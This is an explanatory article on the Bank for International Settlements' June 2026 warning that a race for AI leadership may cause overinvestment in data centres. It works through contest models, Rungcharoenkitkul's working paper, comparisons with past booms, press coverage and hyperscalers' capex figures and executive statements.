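# The BIS warning of June 2026 that a race for AI leadership could cause overinvestment, and its comparison with past technology booms

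## What the BIS said about AI investment in June 2026

On 28 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that companies competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) may be putting more money into data centres, chips and power supplies than the returns will justify. It compared this spending with earlier investment booms in canals, railways, electrification and the internet. Central banks own the BIS, which is based in Basel, Switzerland, and use it to cooperate. It holds accounts for them, hosts the committees in which they agree on standards for banks, and publishes economic research. Journalists often call it the "central bank for central banks", as Axios did in *The AI boom's historical warning*. It has no power over technology companies.

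The BIS gave the warning in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). General Manager Pablo Hernández de Cos presented the report in a speech, *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), as the bank's flagship publication, which gives its view of the main problems facing policymakers. Most of the report covers other topics, such as public debt and digital money. The report discusses AI investment in Chapter I, *Progress and peril* (2026), which reviews the previous twelve months in the world economy.

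In that review, the BIS credited AI with helping growth hold up better than forecasters had feared after the United States raised tariffs steeply in 2025. By some estimates, AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth that year, and rising share prices encouraged households to spend. Then, in late February 2026, conflict in Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and cut the world's oil supply. The BIS asked how long the supports for growth would last. Because growth had come to depend on AI investment, the BIS named its sustainability as one of four "pressure points", along with inflation, financial vulnerabilities and weak public finances.

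The investment is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, are driving the surge. The five in the BIS's headline figure are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is developing AI models, are among the biggest customers for hyperscalers' computing power.

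### Three meanings of overinvestment

Overinvestment is investment above an efficient level, and the BIS and its economists use more than one standard to define that level. When the BIS writes about past booms, it judges investment by what investors get back. When it presents the results of an economic model, it uses the industry's joint profit, which it calls net economic surplus and defines as the AI sector's revenue minus its capex and debt service. The model comes from *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. In the paper, he judges investment by its benefit to society and estimates that the race pushes it about 50% above the socially efficient level.

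The same spending can be profitable for one company's investors, a loss for the industry, and a gain for society. As an invented example, suppose two companies each spend $60 billion on data centres to win a market that will bring the winner $100 billion in revenue and the loser nothing. The winner's investors gain $40 billion and the loser's investors lose $60 billion, so the industry loses $20 billion overall. If customers value the service at $150 billion, society still gains $30 billion. But if one company's data centres would have been enough, the other $60 billion was wasted, and society could have gained $90 billion.

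### The argument of Chapter I

The BIS said the five hyperscalers plan more than $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure across 2025 and 2026. Their commitments are outpacing their earnings and cash flow, and some have borrowed to cover the difference.

To explain the scale of AI investment, the BIS said companies may believe that a few players with superior technology will end up with most of the market. A company that expects this has a reason to invest more than AI's average return would warrant, since falling behind could mean losing the market altogether. Even if the company is right about AI and its own chances, it could add to a total that the industry cannot earn back, because much of the market share it wins comes from rivals.

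Once every company has over-committed, disappointing returns hurt the winners of the race as well as the losers. Lenders and shareholders could then pull back suddenly, and companies that depended on outside money would have to cut capital spending. The BIS thought the damage could spread to the engineering and construction firms that build data centres, whose balance sheets are comparatively weak, and to households, which hold more of their wealth in shares than they did a few decades ago.

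The evidence for these steps is uneven. The spending figure is based on company accounts and executives' statements to investors. The argument about a race depends entirely on the belief in a few dominant winners, but the BIS cited no survey, board paper or executive's statement as evidence of that belief. The loss of financing was a forecast of what might follow a disappointment. No general disappointment had occurred by June 2026, though the credit spreads of some AI firms (the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of default) had begun to widen.

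Shortages can also cause overinvestment. Electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment were all in short supply by mid-2026. This could stall the build-out, since a data centre without power earns nothing, but it could also lead companies to buy too much. A company that fears it will be unable to get power or chips in three years' time signs a long contract for them now. The BIS regarded the shortages as temporary, and the contracts could outlast them. If demand for AI then fell short, the company would still owe the payments.

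This mechanism does not depend on a race for dominance, since a hyperscaler content with its present market share would have the same reason to sign contracts early. A race would make things worse because each early contract leaves less capacity for rivals and gives them a reason to sign sooner. The BIS discussed the idea in one sentence, without figures, and most press coverage did not mention it.

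Finally, the BIS named four precedents: America's canal mania in the 1830s, Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. It wrote that each involved a genuine breakthrough that "attracted capital in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify". Each boom ended in a fall in investment and a recession. The BIS judged overinvestment here by investors' returns, which leaves open whether the canals and railways were worth building for everyone else.

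The BIS wrote that the AI boom resembles the earlier booms in its scale, its pace and the size of the expected productivity gains. It did not claim that the AI boom already shared their defining trait, more capital than the eventual returns could justify, and nobody could have known that in June 2026.

### How strong the claim is

The BIS hedged nearly every step of its argument. It said that the race "may be partly driven" by expected dominance, that competition "raises the risk" of over-commitment, and that the sector's surplus "could turn negative", but only in adverse scenarios. Chapter I does not use the word "bubble", but it does use "exuberance" and refers to growing "complacency" among investors in US shares. The BIS also thought AI could raise productivity significantly over the coming decade, and it cited studies in which AI cut the time for individual tasks by 20 to 50%.

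The evidence for the AI passage is one chart with three panels, each of a different kind:

- The first holds company data: the five hyperscalers' capex as a share of revenue and their debt issuance from 2021 to 2026, with forecasts for the last year.
- The second holds results from Rungcharoenkitkul's model: the sector's net economic surplus at different levels of capex, in one scenario where AI earns its full revenue and another where its productivity falls by half and part of the financing unwinds.
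- The third holds historical series: investment in the four earlier booms and in the AI boom, each as a multiple of its pre-boom trough, the low point before the boom began.

Because none of the chart's panels measures the return on AI investment so far, the chart cannot establish that spending is already too high by any of the three standards. It does show that spending is high, growing fast and vulnerable to bad news.

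Some press accounts left out these qualifications. In *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that the BIS saw a boom "headed for a reckoning". He also wrote that belief in a few dominant winners drives the spending, whereas the BIS had written that it may be part of the reason. He did add that the BIS stops short of calling the boom a bubble. The word does appear in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry, the OECD's *BIS Warns of Global Economic Risks from AI Investment Bubble* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

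Two headlines overstated the danger to the wider economy. *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026) used the word "crash", while the BIS had written of "potential downside risks in the near term". The Next Web went further in its headline for *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026), describing a bust hitting credit "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The BIS did mention 2008, but alongside the brief market panic of March 2020, and it wrote that a repricing of risk "has the potential to be similarly disruptive". It named both higher interest rates and an AI bust as possible triggers.

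金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, quotes Hernández de Cos as warning that competition for market share may already have caused overinvestment. In his prepared speech of 28 June, he called excessive investment "one risk" and placed it in the future. When he talked to reporters, he may have gone further than both the speech and the BIS's report.

### How the assessment changed during 2026

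BIS economists had sounded much calmer in January. Part of the difference is whose views each publication presents. Staff write bulletins and working papers under their own names, with a notice that their views are not necessarily those of the BIS. The Annual Economic Report has a similar notice, but it covers only the member central banks, so the June warning is the BIS's own view.

The BIS's *Quarterly Review, December 2025* (2025), a regular survey of financial markets, focused on the AI boom in equities and investors' unease about stretched valuations. A month later, in *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) examined the investment itself. They judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", and that the rise in AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". The rise was around 1% of US GDP, roughly the same as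 in the US shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dotcom boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to its economy.

They noted that hyperscalers were moving from cash to debt and that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. They also pointed out that the dotcom boom, though small relative to GDP, had led to the sharpest slowdown of the booms they compared. In June, Chapter I added an argument about a race for dominance, which they had not made.

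The June chart also uses a different measure. It compares booms by growth from a low point, which can make a boom that starts small look enormous, while Aldasoro and colleagues compared them by their size relative to the economy. So the contrast between "not particularly large" in January and a worrying "scale and pace" in June comes partly from the different measures, and is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems.

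*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026), a staff contribution to the Quarterly Review published on 16 March, reported that hyperscalers had issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. It described deals that keep further debt off the companies' balance sheets as "shadow borrowing". *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) covered the same subject in October.

Two staff papers followed the June report within a month. Rungcharoenkitkul's working paper came out on 14 July, and the trade publication PYMNTS covered it that day as a new BIS report, under the headline *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026). The 50% estimate comes from this working paper and is one economist's calculation. The BIS used his model for its chart in June, but Chapter I does not contain the estimate.

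In the other paper, a staff bulletin of 28 July titled *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) called it a key risk that expectations of AI "may be overly optimistic", which would make overinvestment more likely. They used the word "bubbles" only for asset prices in countries with large windfalls from AI exports. Unlike in January, a staff bulletin now named overinvestment as a risk, but they attributed it to mistaken forecasts and not to rivalry. Better information about AI's returns would correct excessive optimism, but companies in a race might still overspend even if they all forecast the returns correctly.

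By September, Hernández de Cos was putting rivalry first. In his Mumbai speech, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026), he described an "investment arms race" as a key feature of the AI market that raises the risk of a bust, without the report's qualifier "may be partly". He cited the same four booms as the report and was just as careful about the outcome, saying, "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead."

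## The economic model of a race for market leadership

The BIS argues that rivalry can cause overinvestment even if no firm makes a mistake. A new data centre earns its owner some revenue that is new to the industry and some that would have gone to a rival. Both are worth the same to the owner, but only the new revenue is a gain for the industry as a whole.

Economists model this problem as a contest, in which rivals spend to win a larger share of a prize and cannot recover their spending if they lose. Lobbying and patent races are the usual examples.

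### A worked example with five firms

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not the BIS's calibration. Five identical firms invest a total of K in AI, and the industry's revenue is 2√K. Revenue therefore grows more slowly than investment, so quadrupling K from 1 to 4 only doubles revenue, from 2 to 4. The firms share the revenue in proportion to what each has invested. One unit could stand for $100 billion, but its size doesn't affect the argument.

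If the five firms acted as one company, they would choose the K that maximizes their joint profit, 2√K − K. Additional investment adds revenue at a rate of 1/√K and cost at a rate of 1, so joint profit peaks at K = 1, where the two rates are equal. Revenue is then 2 and joint profit is 1. Each firm spends 0.2 and makes a profit of 0.2.

If one firm raises its spending from 0.2 to 0.3, industry revenue goes up by 0.098, slightly less than the extra 0.1 spent, so the industry's total profit falls slightly. But the firm's share of revenue rises from 20% to 27%, and its own revenue goes up by 0.172. Of this, 0.098 is new to the industry and 0.074 comes from the other four firms. The firm's profit rises from 0.2 to 0.272.

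The others have the same incentive. To find where the spending stops, let x be one firm's spending and hold its rivals' spending fixed. The firm's profit is its share of industry revenue minus its cost:

(x/K) × 2√K − x = 2x/√K − x

Spending a little more changes this profit at a rate of

2/√K − x/K^(3/2) − 1

The 2/√K is the industry's average revenue per unit of investment, which the firm earns on each unit it adds. The x/K^(3/2) is what the firm loses on its existing investment because the added unit lowers that average. The 1 is the cost of the added unit. The firm stops investing when the whole expression equals zero. The five firms are identical, so each invests a fifth of the total. Substituting x = K/5 turns the condition into 1.8/√K = 1, which gives K = 3.24.

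Each firm now spends 0.648, industry revenue is 3.6, and the joint surplus has fallen from 1 to 0.36. No firm can raise its profit by cutting spending on its own. If one went back to spending 0.2 while the others still spent 0.648, its profit would fall from 0.072 to 0.039. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly describes hyperscalers' capex as partly defensive, since a cloud company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return.

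Racing also leaves firms much less able to absorb a fall in revenue. If revenue halves, the efficient investment of 1 brings in 1 and breaks even, while the racing firms' investment of 3.24 brings in 1.8 and loses 1.44. The racing firms lose money once revenue falls by more than 10%.

The number of rivals matters too, as the same calculation with other numbers of firms shows:

| Firms in the race | Total investment | Revenue | Joint surplus | Joint surplus if revenue halves |
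|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several acting as one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Five | 3.24 | 3.6 | 0.36 | −1.44 |
| Ten | 3.61 | 3.8 | 0.19 | −1.71 |
| Very many | close to 4 | close to 4 | close to 0 | close to −2 |

Adding a second firm more than doubles investment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* has a related result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In that model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms increases the industry's total speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

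The five-firm example assumes a fairly mild contest, in which a firm that spends twice as much as a rival earns only twice the revenue. In a winner-take-most market, where a few leaders earn most of the profit, it would earn more than twice the revenue. Raising each firm's spending to the power 1.125 before calculating the shares is a small change that captures this effect. The five firms then invest 4 in total and earn 4, leaving no surplus.

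### Working Paper 1367

*The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models a much more complex contest, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and choose when to commit their money. They can also borrow and hold stakes in one another.

Nobody yet knows how much AI will earn. A company with no rivals could wait to see how demand develops and build accordingly, but a company in a race would lose its head start by waiting, so it commits before it has that information. Rungcharoenkitkul found that this rush makes a bust more likely and leaves firms more exposed to one.

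Debt can turn a poor return into a default. Suppose, ignoring interest, that each firm in the worked example borrowed 60% of what it spent, and that revenue then halves. At the efficient level, each firm owes 0.12 and takes in 0.2, so it can repay. In the race, each firm owes 0.39 and takes in 0.36, so all five default at once.

That can lead to a fire sale, a forced sale of assets at a low price when the natural buyers are also short of money. AI chips and the buildings designed around them have few other uses, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the resulting losses grow with the amount of debt. He cites Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), which argued more generally that specialised assets sell at low prices when a whole industry is in trouble.

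The model also includes circular financing, in which a supplier takes a stake in a customer that commits to buying the supplier's chips or computing power. For example, a hyperscaler might invest $10 billion in an AI lab that promises to spend $10 billion on the hyperscaler's data centres. If the lab fails, the hyperscaler loses both the value of its stake and an important customer, and it may already have built the data centres. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found overlaps between investment and supply relationships in 46.4% of investment deals between AI firms, by value, from 2021 to 2025.

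Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to match data from company accounts and disclosed deals. His estimate of 50% overinvestment comes from what he calls a conservative baseline. If demand is less elastic, investment rises to about three times the socially efficient level. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the boom can last only if AI turns out to be highly productive.

Elasticity measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. If demand is inelastic, extra computing power mostly pushes the price down, so the industry gains little new revenue and an expanding firm takes most of its earnings from rivals. The worked example assumes an elasticity of 2, meaning a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, and the five firms invest 3.24 times the amount that maximises their joint profit. The multiple falls to about 2.5 with an elasticity of 5 and rises to about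 six with an elasticity of 1.25. These multiples are measured against joint profit and Rungcharoenkitkul's against the benefit to society, so 3.24 is close to his upper figure only by coincidence.

His range is wide enough to change the policy question. A third of the investment is excess if it reaches 1.5 times the efficient level, and two thirds is excess if it reaches three times that level. One of the most important facts about the boom is therefore how much more computing power customers will buy as it gets cheaper, but companies have sold modern AI services for only a few years.

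The paper's summary and abstract do not state the elasticity behind either figure, the number of dominant positions, how fast hardware loses value, or its price in a fire sale. They call the baseline conservative without listing the choices that make it so. They also do not specify whether the socially efficient level includes everything customers gain beyond what they pay. Including all of these gains could reverse the result, as the worked example below shows.

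The paper ends with a separate network analysis, in which Rungcharoenkitkul traces how one firm's failure could spread to others through their financial exposures. He finds that the danger is greater when the network is more concentrated. The analysis covers only the damage after a failure, not how likely the first failure is or whether firms invested too much.

### The two scenarios in the BIS chart

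In June, the BIS used the model to plot two curves of the sector's net economic surplus against the AI capex that companies commit over 2025 to 2030. The capex axis runs from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion, and the surplus axis from minus $4 trillion to plus $4 trillion. The curve labelled "AI delivers" shows the full-revenue scenario, and the one labelled "AI disappoints" shows the halved-productivity scenario. In the halved-productivity scenario, part of the financing also unwinds, as some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs dissolve and indebted firms sell assets in fire sales.

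As in the five-firm example, the surplus shrinks as competition drives up capex. But the BIS's bad scenario combines weaker technology with financial trouble, so the two curves don't show how much of the loss would remain if AI disappointed but financing held up.

The BIS assumed the 50% fall in productivity rather than estimating it from data on AI's performance, and did not attach a probability to it. The chart therefore shows only what would happen to the surplus if productivity halved. A smaller fall would do less damage, but the BIS did not report how large a fall the sector could withstand.

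Chapter I also defines the surplus loosely. In the text, it is total payoff minus investment costs, but in the note under the chart, it is revenue minus both capex and debt service. Debt service usually includes loan repayments as well as interest. If a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, subtracting both the construction cost and the loan repayment counts the same $10 billion twice. Subtracting only the interest would avoid this. The BIS does not specify in the note whether it subtracted the repayments or only the interest.

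The surplus could also look too high because the note's definition does not mention the cost of running data centres, such as power, cooling and staff. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* includes these costs in a simplified test of whether hyperscalers' investment pays. To pass, each year's AI revenue must cover capex divided by the useful life of the equipment, plus running costs and the cost of capital. In an invented example, $100 billion of equipment lasts five years, costs $15 billion a year to run and has to earn 10% a year for those who financed it. It needs revenue of $45 billion a year ($20 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion), or about $58 billion if it lasts only three years. This is a test of investors' returns, and a company could fail it even while the BIS's surplus for the sector was positive.

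The chart also marks cumulative capital spending to date and a projection of $3–4 trillion for 2030 by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia sells much of the equipment this spending buys, so he has an interest in a high number. Companies that have not yet signed contracts could still spend less, which would move the sector to the left on the chart, where its surplus is higher.

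### Whether society loses too

An industry can invest more than is best for its own profits but less than is best for society. In the worked example, if the total benefit to society is m times the industry's revenue, society's net benefit is 2m√K − K, which is largest when investment K equals m². If companies capture the entire benefit, m is 1 and the best investment is 1, so the race produces too much investment for both the industry and society. If m is 1.8, the best investment for society is 3.24, which is what the race produces. If m is higher than 1.8, the race produces too little for society.

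An ordinary market with a single price already gives a multiple of 2 in this example. The keenest customers would have paid far more than the price, and the most that all customers would have paid adds up to 4√K, twice the revenue of 2√K. The best investment for society is then 4, and the race falls about a fifth short of that. The five firms therefore overinvest if only their own returns are counted, but not if their customers' gains are included. Since Rungcharoenkitkul found overinvestment by society's standard, his model must either give less weight to customers' gains or include another source of waste.

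*The AI investment race* cites two classic papers on possible sources of such waste. In one of them, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled firms racing to make a discovery. Each firm pays for its research at the start, more research brings the expected date of success forward, and the first to succeed takes the prize. Loury found that the firms spend too much even if the prize equals the full social value of the discovery, because each ignores the chance that its own success will make the others' research worthless.

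In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston studied markets in which each new firm pays a fixed cost to enter. A new firm that sells the same product as existing firms can cover that cost largely by taking their customers, so too many firms enter. If products differ, too few firms may enter, because customers value variety and a newcomer cannot charge them for all of that value.

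Training a leading AI model is a fixed cost of this kind. Five labs that train nearly identical models pay it five times, and the fifth model adds little that customers could not already get. Customers do benefit from the duplication if the models have different strengths or if the fifth lab forces the other four to cut prices. Data centres are harder to classify, because a hyperscaler that loses the race can rent its computing power to the winner if there is still demand for it.

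There is also a strong argument that a race could bring investment closer to what society needs, even if it looks reckless to shareholders. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the benefit from innovation as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. Companies that expect to keep so little of the benefit have too weak a reason to innovate.

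The 2.2% figure is an average over all innovation, including ideas that competitors copied freely for decades. Much AI capex buys chips and buildings, which nobody can copy for free, so the m of about 45 that the figure implies is probably too high for AI. At that value, no imaginable data-centre boom would be too large. Overinvestment also depends on the benefit of the last dollar spent. Even if AI is enormously valuable to society, the last $500 billion of spending could add almost nothing if it paid for a duplicate of something that already existed.

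Nordhaus's finding therefore weakens the inference that poor returns for investors mean a loss for society, though it does not rule out waste. Settling the question for AI would require an estimate of how much faster or better the technology becomes because five companies are racing instead of two, and neither Rungcharoenkitkul's summary nor the BIS chart contains one.

### Other explanations of investment booms

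Companies can also overinvest because they misjudge their rivals. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied the market for dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain. When shipping earnings were high, owners ordered more ships and later earned poor returns. Ships take a long time to build, and they concluded that owners expected high earnings to last and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order in the meantime.

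This error can do more damage than a race. In the worked example, if each of the five firms wrongly expects its four rivals to stay at the cooperative level of 0.2 each, its best choice is to invest about 1.17. When all five do this, they invest 5.87 in total and earn 4.85, so they lose about 1.03 even though AI has delivered everything they hoped for.

The racing firms kept a surplus of 0.36 in the same circumstances, which offers a way to distinguish the two explanations. A firm that understands the race will not join it if it expects to lose money on average. If AI succeeds technically and demand matches the forecasts, but the industry still loses money because capacity exceeded what anyone had planned for, Greenwood and Hanson's explanation fits better. In that case, better information about rivals' plans would help.

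In *Technological Innovation and Real Investment Booms and Busts* (2007), Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer trace overinvestment to the behaviour of investors. In their model, people care how rich they are compared with those around them, partly because they compete for scarce things such as housing. If their neighbours hold shares in a new technology, staying out is risky because the technology might succeed and leave them relatively poorer. They therefore buy shares too, accepting a poor expected return to avoid falling behind.

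Companies can then raise money cheaply whether or not they are racing each other. A hyperscaler's managers might have only modest expectations of dominating the market and still build, because shareholders reward them for it. If this explanation is right, expected returns on AI shares should be low in general. It would apply equally to a market with one AI company or five, whereas a race requires at least two.

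*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes a different kind of cycle, in which investment follows demand and overshoots it. Demand depends on hype and reputation. When the potential market is large, demand recovers quickly after a bust and sets off another rush of investment, so successive booms and busts tend to get bigger. The cycle can occur even if there is no prize for coming first and firms do not misjudge their rivals.

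These mechanisms can operate together, and their effects would add up. A hyperscaler could be racing for market share while also underestimating its competitors' plans and raising money from investors who fear missing out. A model that includes only the race might then overstate how much of the spending the race causes.

### What a calibrated model can prove

Rungcharoenkitkul's calibration shows that the BIS's explanation is coherent and that a race could produce a large excess of investment under parameters drawn from AI companies' accounts. It also identifies features that increase the excess, such as inelastic demand and early commitment. The calibration indicates that the excess might be 50%, a size that a verbal argument alone could not have established.

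The model assumes that companies are racing for leadership, so evidence that they are has to come from the companies themselves. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, Rungcharoenkitkul wrote that the potential demand for AI services is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion. He raised doubts about the boom only "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions".

An outsider cannot tell from spending alone whether firms are racing or a monopolist expects high revenue. In the worked example, five racing firms invest a total of 3.24 when industry revenue is 2√K. A monopolist would invest the same amount if it expected revenue of 3.6√K. Internal forecasts would distinguish the two cases, because the monopolist would expect revenue of 6.48 and the racing firms only 3.6. Actual revenue would be a less reliable guide, since a total of 3.6 could mean that the racing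 firms were right or that the monopolist was too optimistic.

Matching announcements, in which one hyperscaler raises its budget and the others follow, do not prove that there is a race. In the worked example, if four of the firms raised their combined spending from 2.59 to 3, the fifth would do best to cut its own from 0.65 to 0.47, because there would be less left to win. Firms in the example overspend because each gains at the others' expense, and they need not copy one another to do so. Real hyperscalers might copy each other in a race where falling behind means losing everything, but they might also do so because they have all seen the same rise in demand.

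The model is not fully independent of the BIS's comparison with past booms. According to the notes to the BIS chart, it was calibrated partly on evidence from historical technology booms. If it produces a boom and bust like those of the past, some of the resemblance comes from that evidence. The BIS printed the model's results beside the historical series, but the two panels together support its warning less strongly than two unrelated pieces of evidence would.

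## Evidence that AI companies are investing because of a race

The five hyperscalers' capex barely changed between 2022 and 2023, and their plans for 2026 are about five times that level. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes its figures from company filings and adds its own estimates for 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog that tracks these budgets, lists the guidance that four of the companies gave on their third-quarter earnings calls. The table, in billions of dollars, uses Fitzgerald's October figures for those four companies in 2026 and Wachter and Wachter's figures for everything else.

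| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | about 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | about 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 9 | 7 | 21 | about 65 | 105 |
| Total | 150 | 226 | 381 | about 795 | 1,090 |

Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for financial years ending in June, while its $170 billion figure is for the calendar year 2026. This change in reporting period accounts for part of the increase from $65 billion.

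The companies' spending guidance for 2027 is still vague. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta declined to give a specific outlook but plans to keep investing heavily, according to Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on its October results. In Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), analyst Melissa Otto of S&P Global puts capital spending on technology infrastructure at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

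Meta's capital expenditure (capex) was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 54% of its revenue, up from 38% a year earlier. Microsoft's capex was 49% of revenue, based on figures in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Alphabet's capex of $51.4 billion was 40% of the revenue given in *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion* (Li, 2026). Amazon's ratio is hard to compare with the others because of its huge retail sales. These ratios are high for companies that used to need little equipment for each dollar of sales, but a company might spend this much either because it fears its rivals or because it has customers waiting.

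### What executives have said

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He meant the risk to Google, not to the industry or society. He said that if Google built too much, it could use the surplus elsewhere in its business, but that not being at the front had a much bigger downside.

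Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If Meta planned for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years and it came in three, he said, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expected to be the most important technology in history. On Meta's earnings call the following month, he said he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. In the brokerage Longport's summary of the call, the worst case was that Meta would have built capacity a few years early and would gradually find a use for it.

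Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. Three months earlier, he had told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that someone would lose a phenomenal amount of money. The two remarks are compatible if he expected the losses to fall on others.

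Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more cautious. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that everybody would race and there would be an overbuild. He looked forward to leasing some of the capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028. That November he told Patel that he did not want to be stuck with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. Microsoft has nevertheless kept raising its planned capital spending.

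Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that an AI lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power to match an expected rate of growth and that growth came a year late. He also suspected that some competitors had not done the calculations. He was more cautious about timing than scale. Wachter and Wachter note that he also expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

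A monopolist could also make Pichai's and Zuckerberg's comparison of risks, even though it sounds like racing. Suppose an idle data centre loses its owner $1 billion, and not having one when customers want it costs $3 billion in profit. The owner should keep building until the chance that customers want the next data centre falls to one in four, where the expected gain (a quarter of $3 billion) equals the expected loss (three quarters of $1 billion). Building the last data centre is therefore reasonable even though it will probably stand idle.

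The $3 billion figure depends on the company having rivals. A monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go, so many of them will wait, and a missing data centre might cost the monopolist only $1 billion. It would then stop building when the chance fell to one in two. When there are rivals, the customers leave and may not come back. Pichai's remarks about being at the front and Zuckerberg's about leading therefore point most clearly to a race, because both concern a company's position relative to others. Neither said that only a few companies would survive, a belief that the BIS suggested might partly drive the spending.

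There are reasons to discount all of this evidence. Executives on earnings calls want shareholders to accept the spending, and customer demand is a more reassuring explanation than fear of a competitor. Competition authorities can use talk of dominance against a company in court, so executives who hope for it may not say so. Altman needed other companies to build the data centres OpenAI would use, and a glut would have lowered the price OpenAI paid. Amodei's remark about careless competitors made Anthropic look prudent. Companies may also announce heavy spending to persuade rivals that catching up is hopeless.

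Pichai's statement may also be out of date. When he weighed the risks of underinvesting and overinvesting, Alphabet was on track to spend $53 billion that year. It now plans to spend almost four times as much, so the risk of overinvesting has presumably grown.

### Orders from waiting customers

In October 2026, the companies mostly explained their investment by saying they could not keep up with demand. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft had planned to spend more than $50 billion in the quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48%. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In July, Pichai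 had already attributed the cloud business's 82% growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he believed that its cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He said it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He was describing an opportunity that customers have brought forward. A sceptic could also see evidence of a race, since part of the reason Amazon can't spend that slowly is that its rivals Microsoft and Google won't do so.

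A company that can rent out its data centres as soon as they open has reason to build more even without a race. This explanation works well for the cloud businesses but less well for Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and has the highest ratio of capex to revenue of the three. Meta can use the computing power itself, including for its advertising systems, but some of it is for new products, which Meta is spending on before it has the customers for them. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta described its new AI system, Muse, as very compute-intensive to run, and expected it to become profitable only once it was cheaper to run and its revenue had reached scale.

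Cloud companies' orders can also come from a race among their customers. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI to use two gigawatts of its computing capacity and by Anthropic to use five. (The industry measures large data centres by the power they draw.) At their working figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the two commitments account for almost $90 billion of investment. OpenAI and Anthropic are also each other's closest competitors. If each is ordering computing power to outdo the other, Amazon is investing because of their race, even though it is filling genuine orders.

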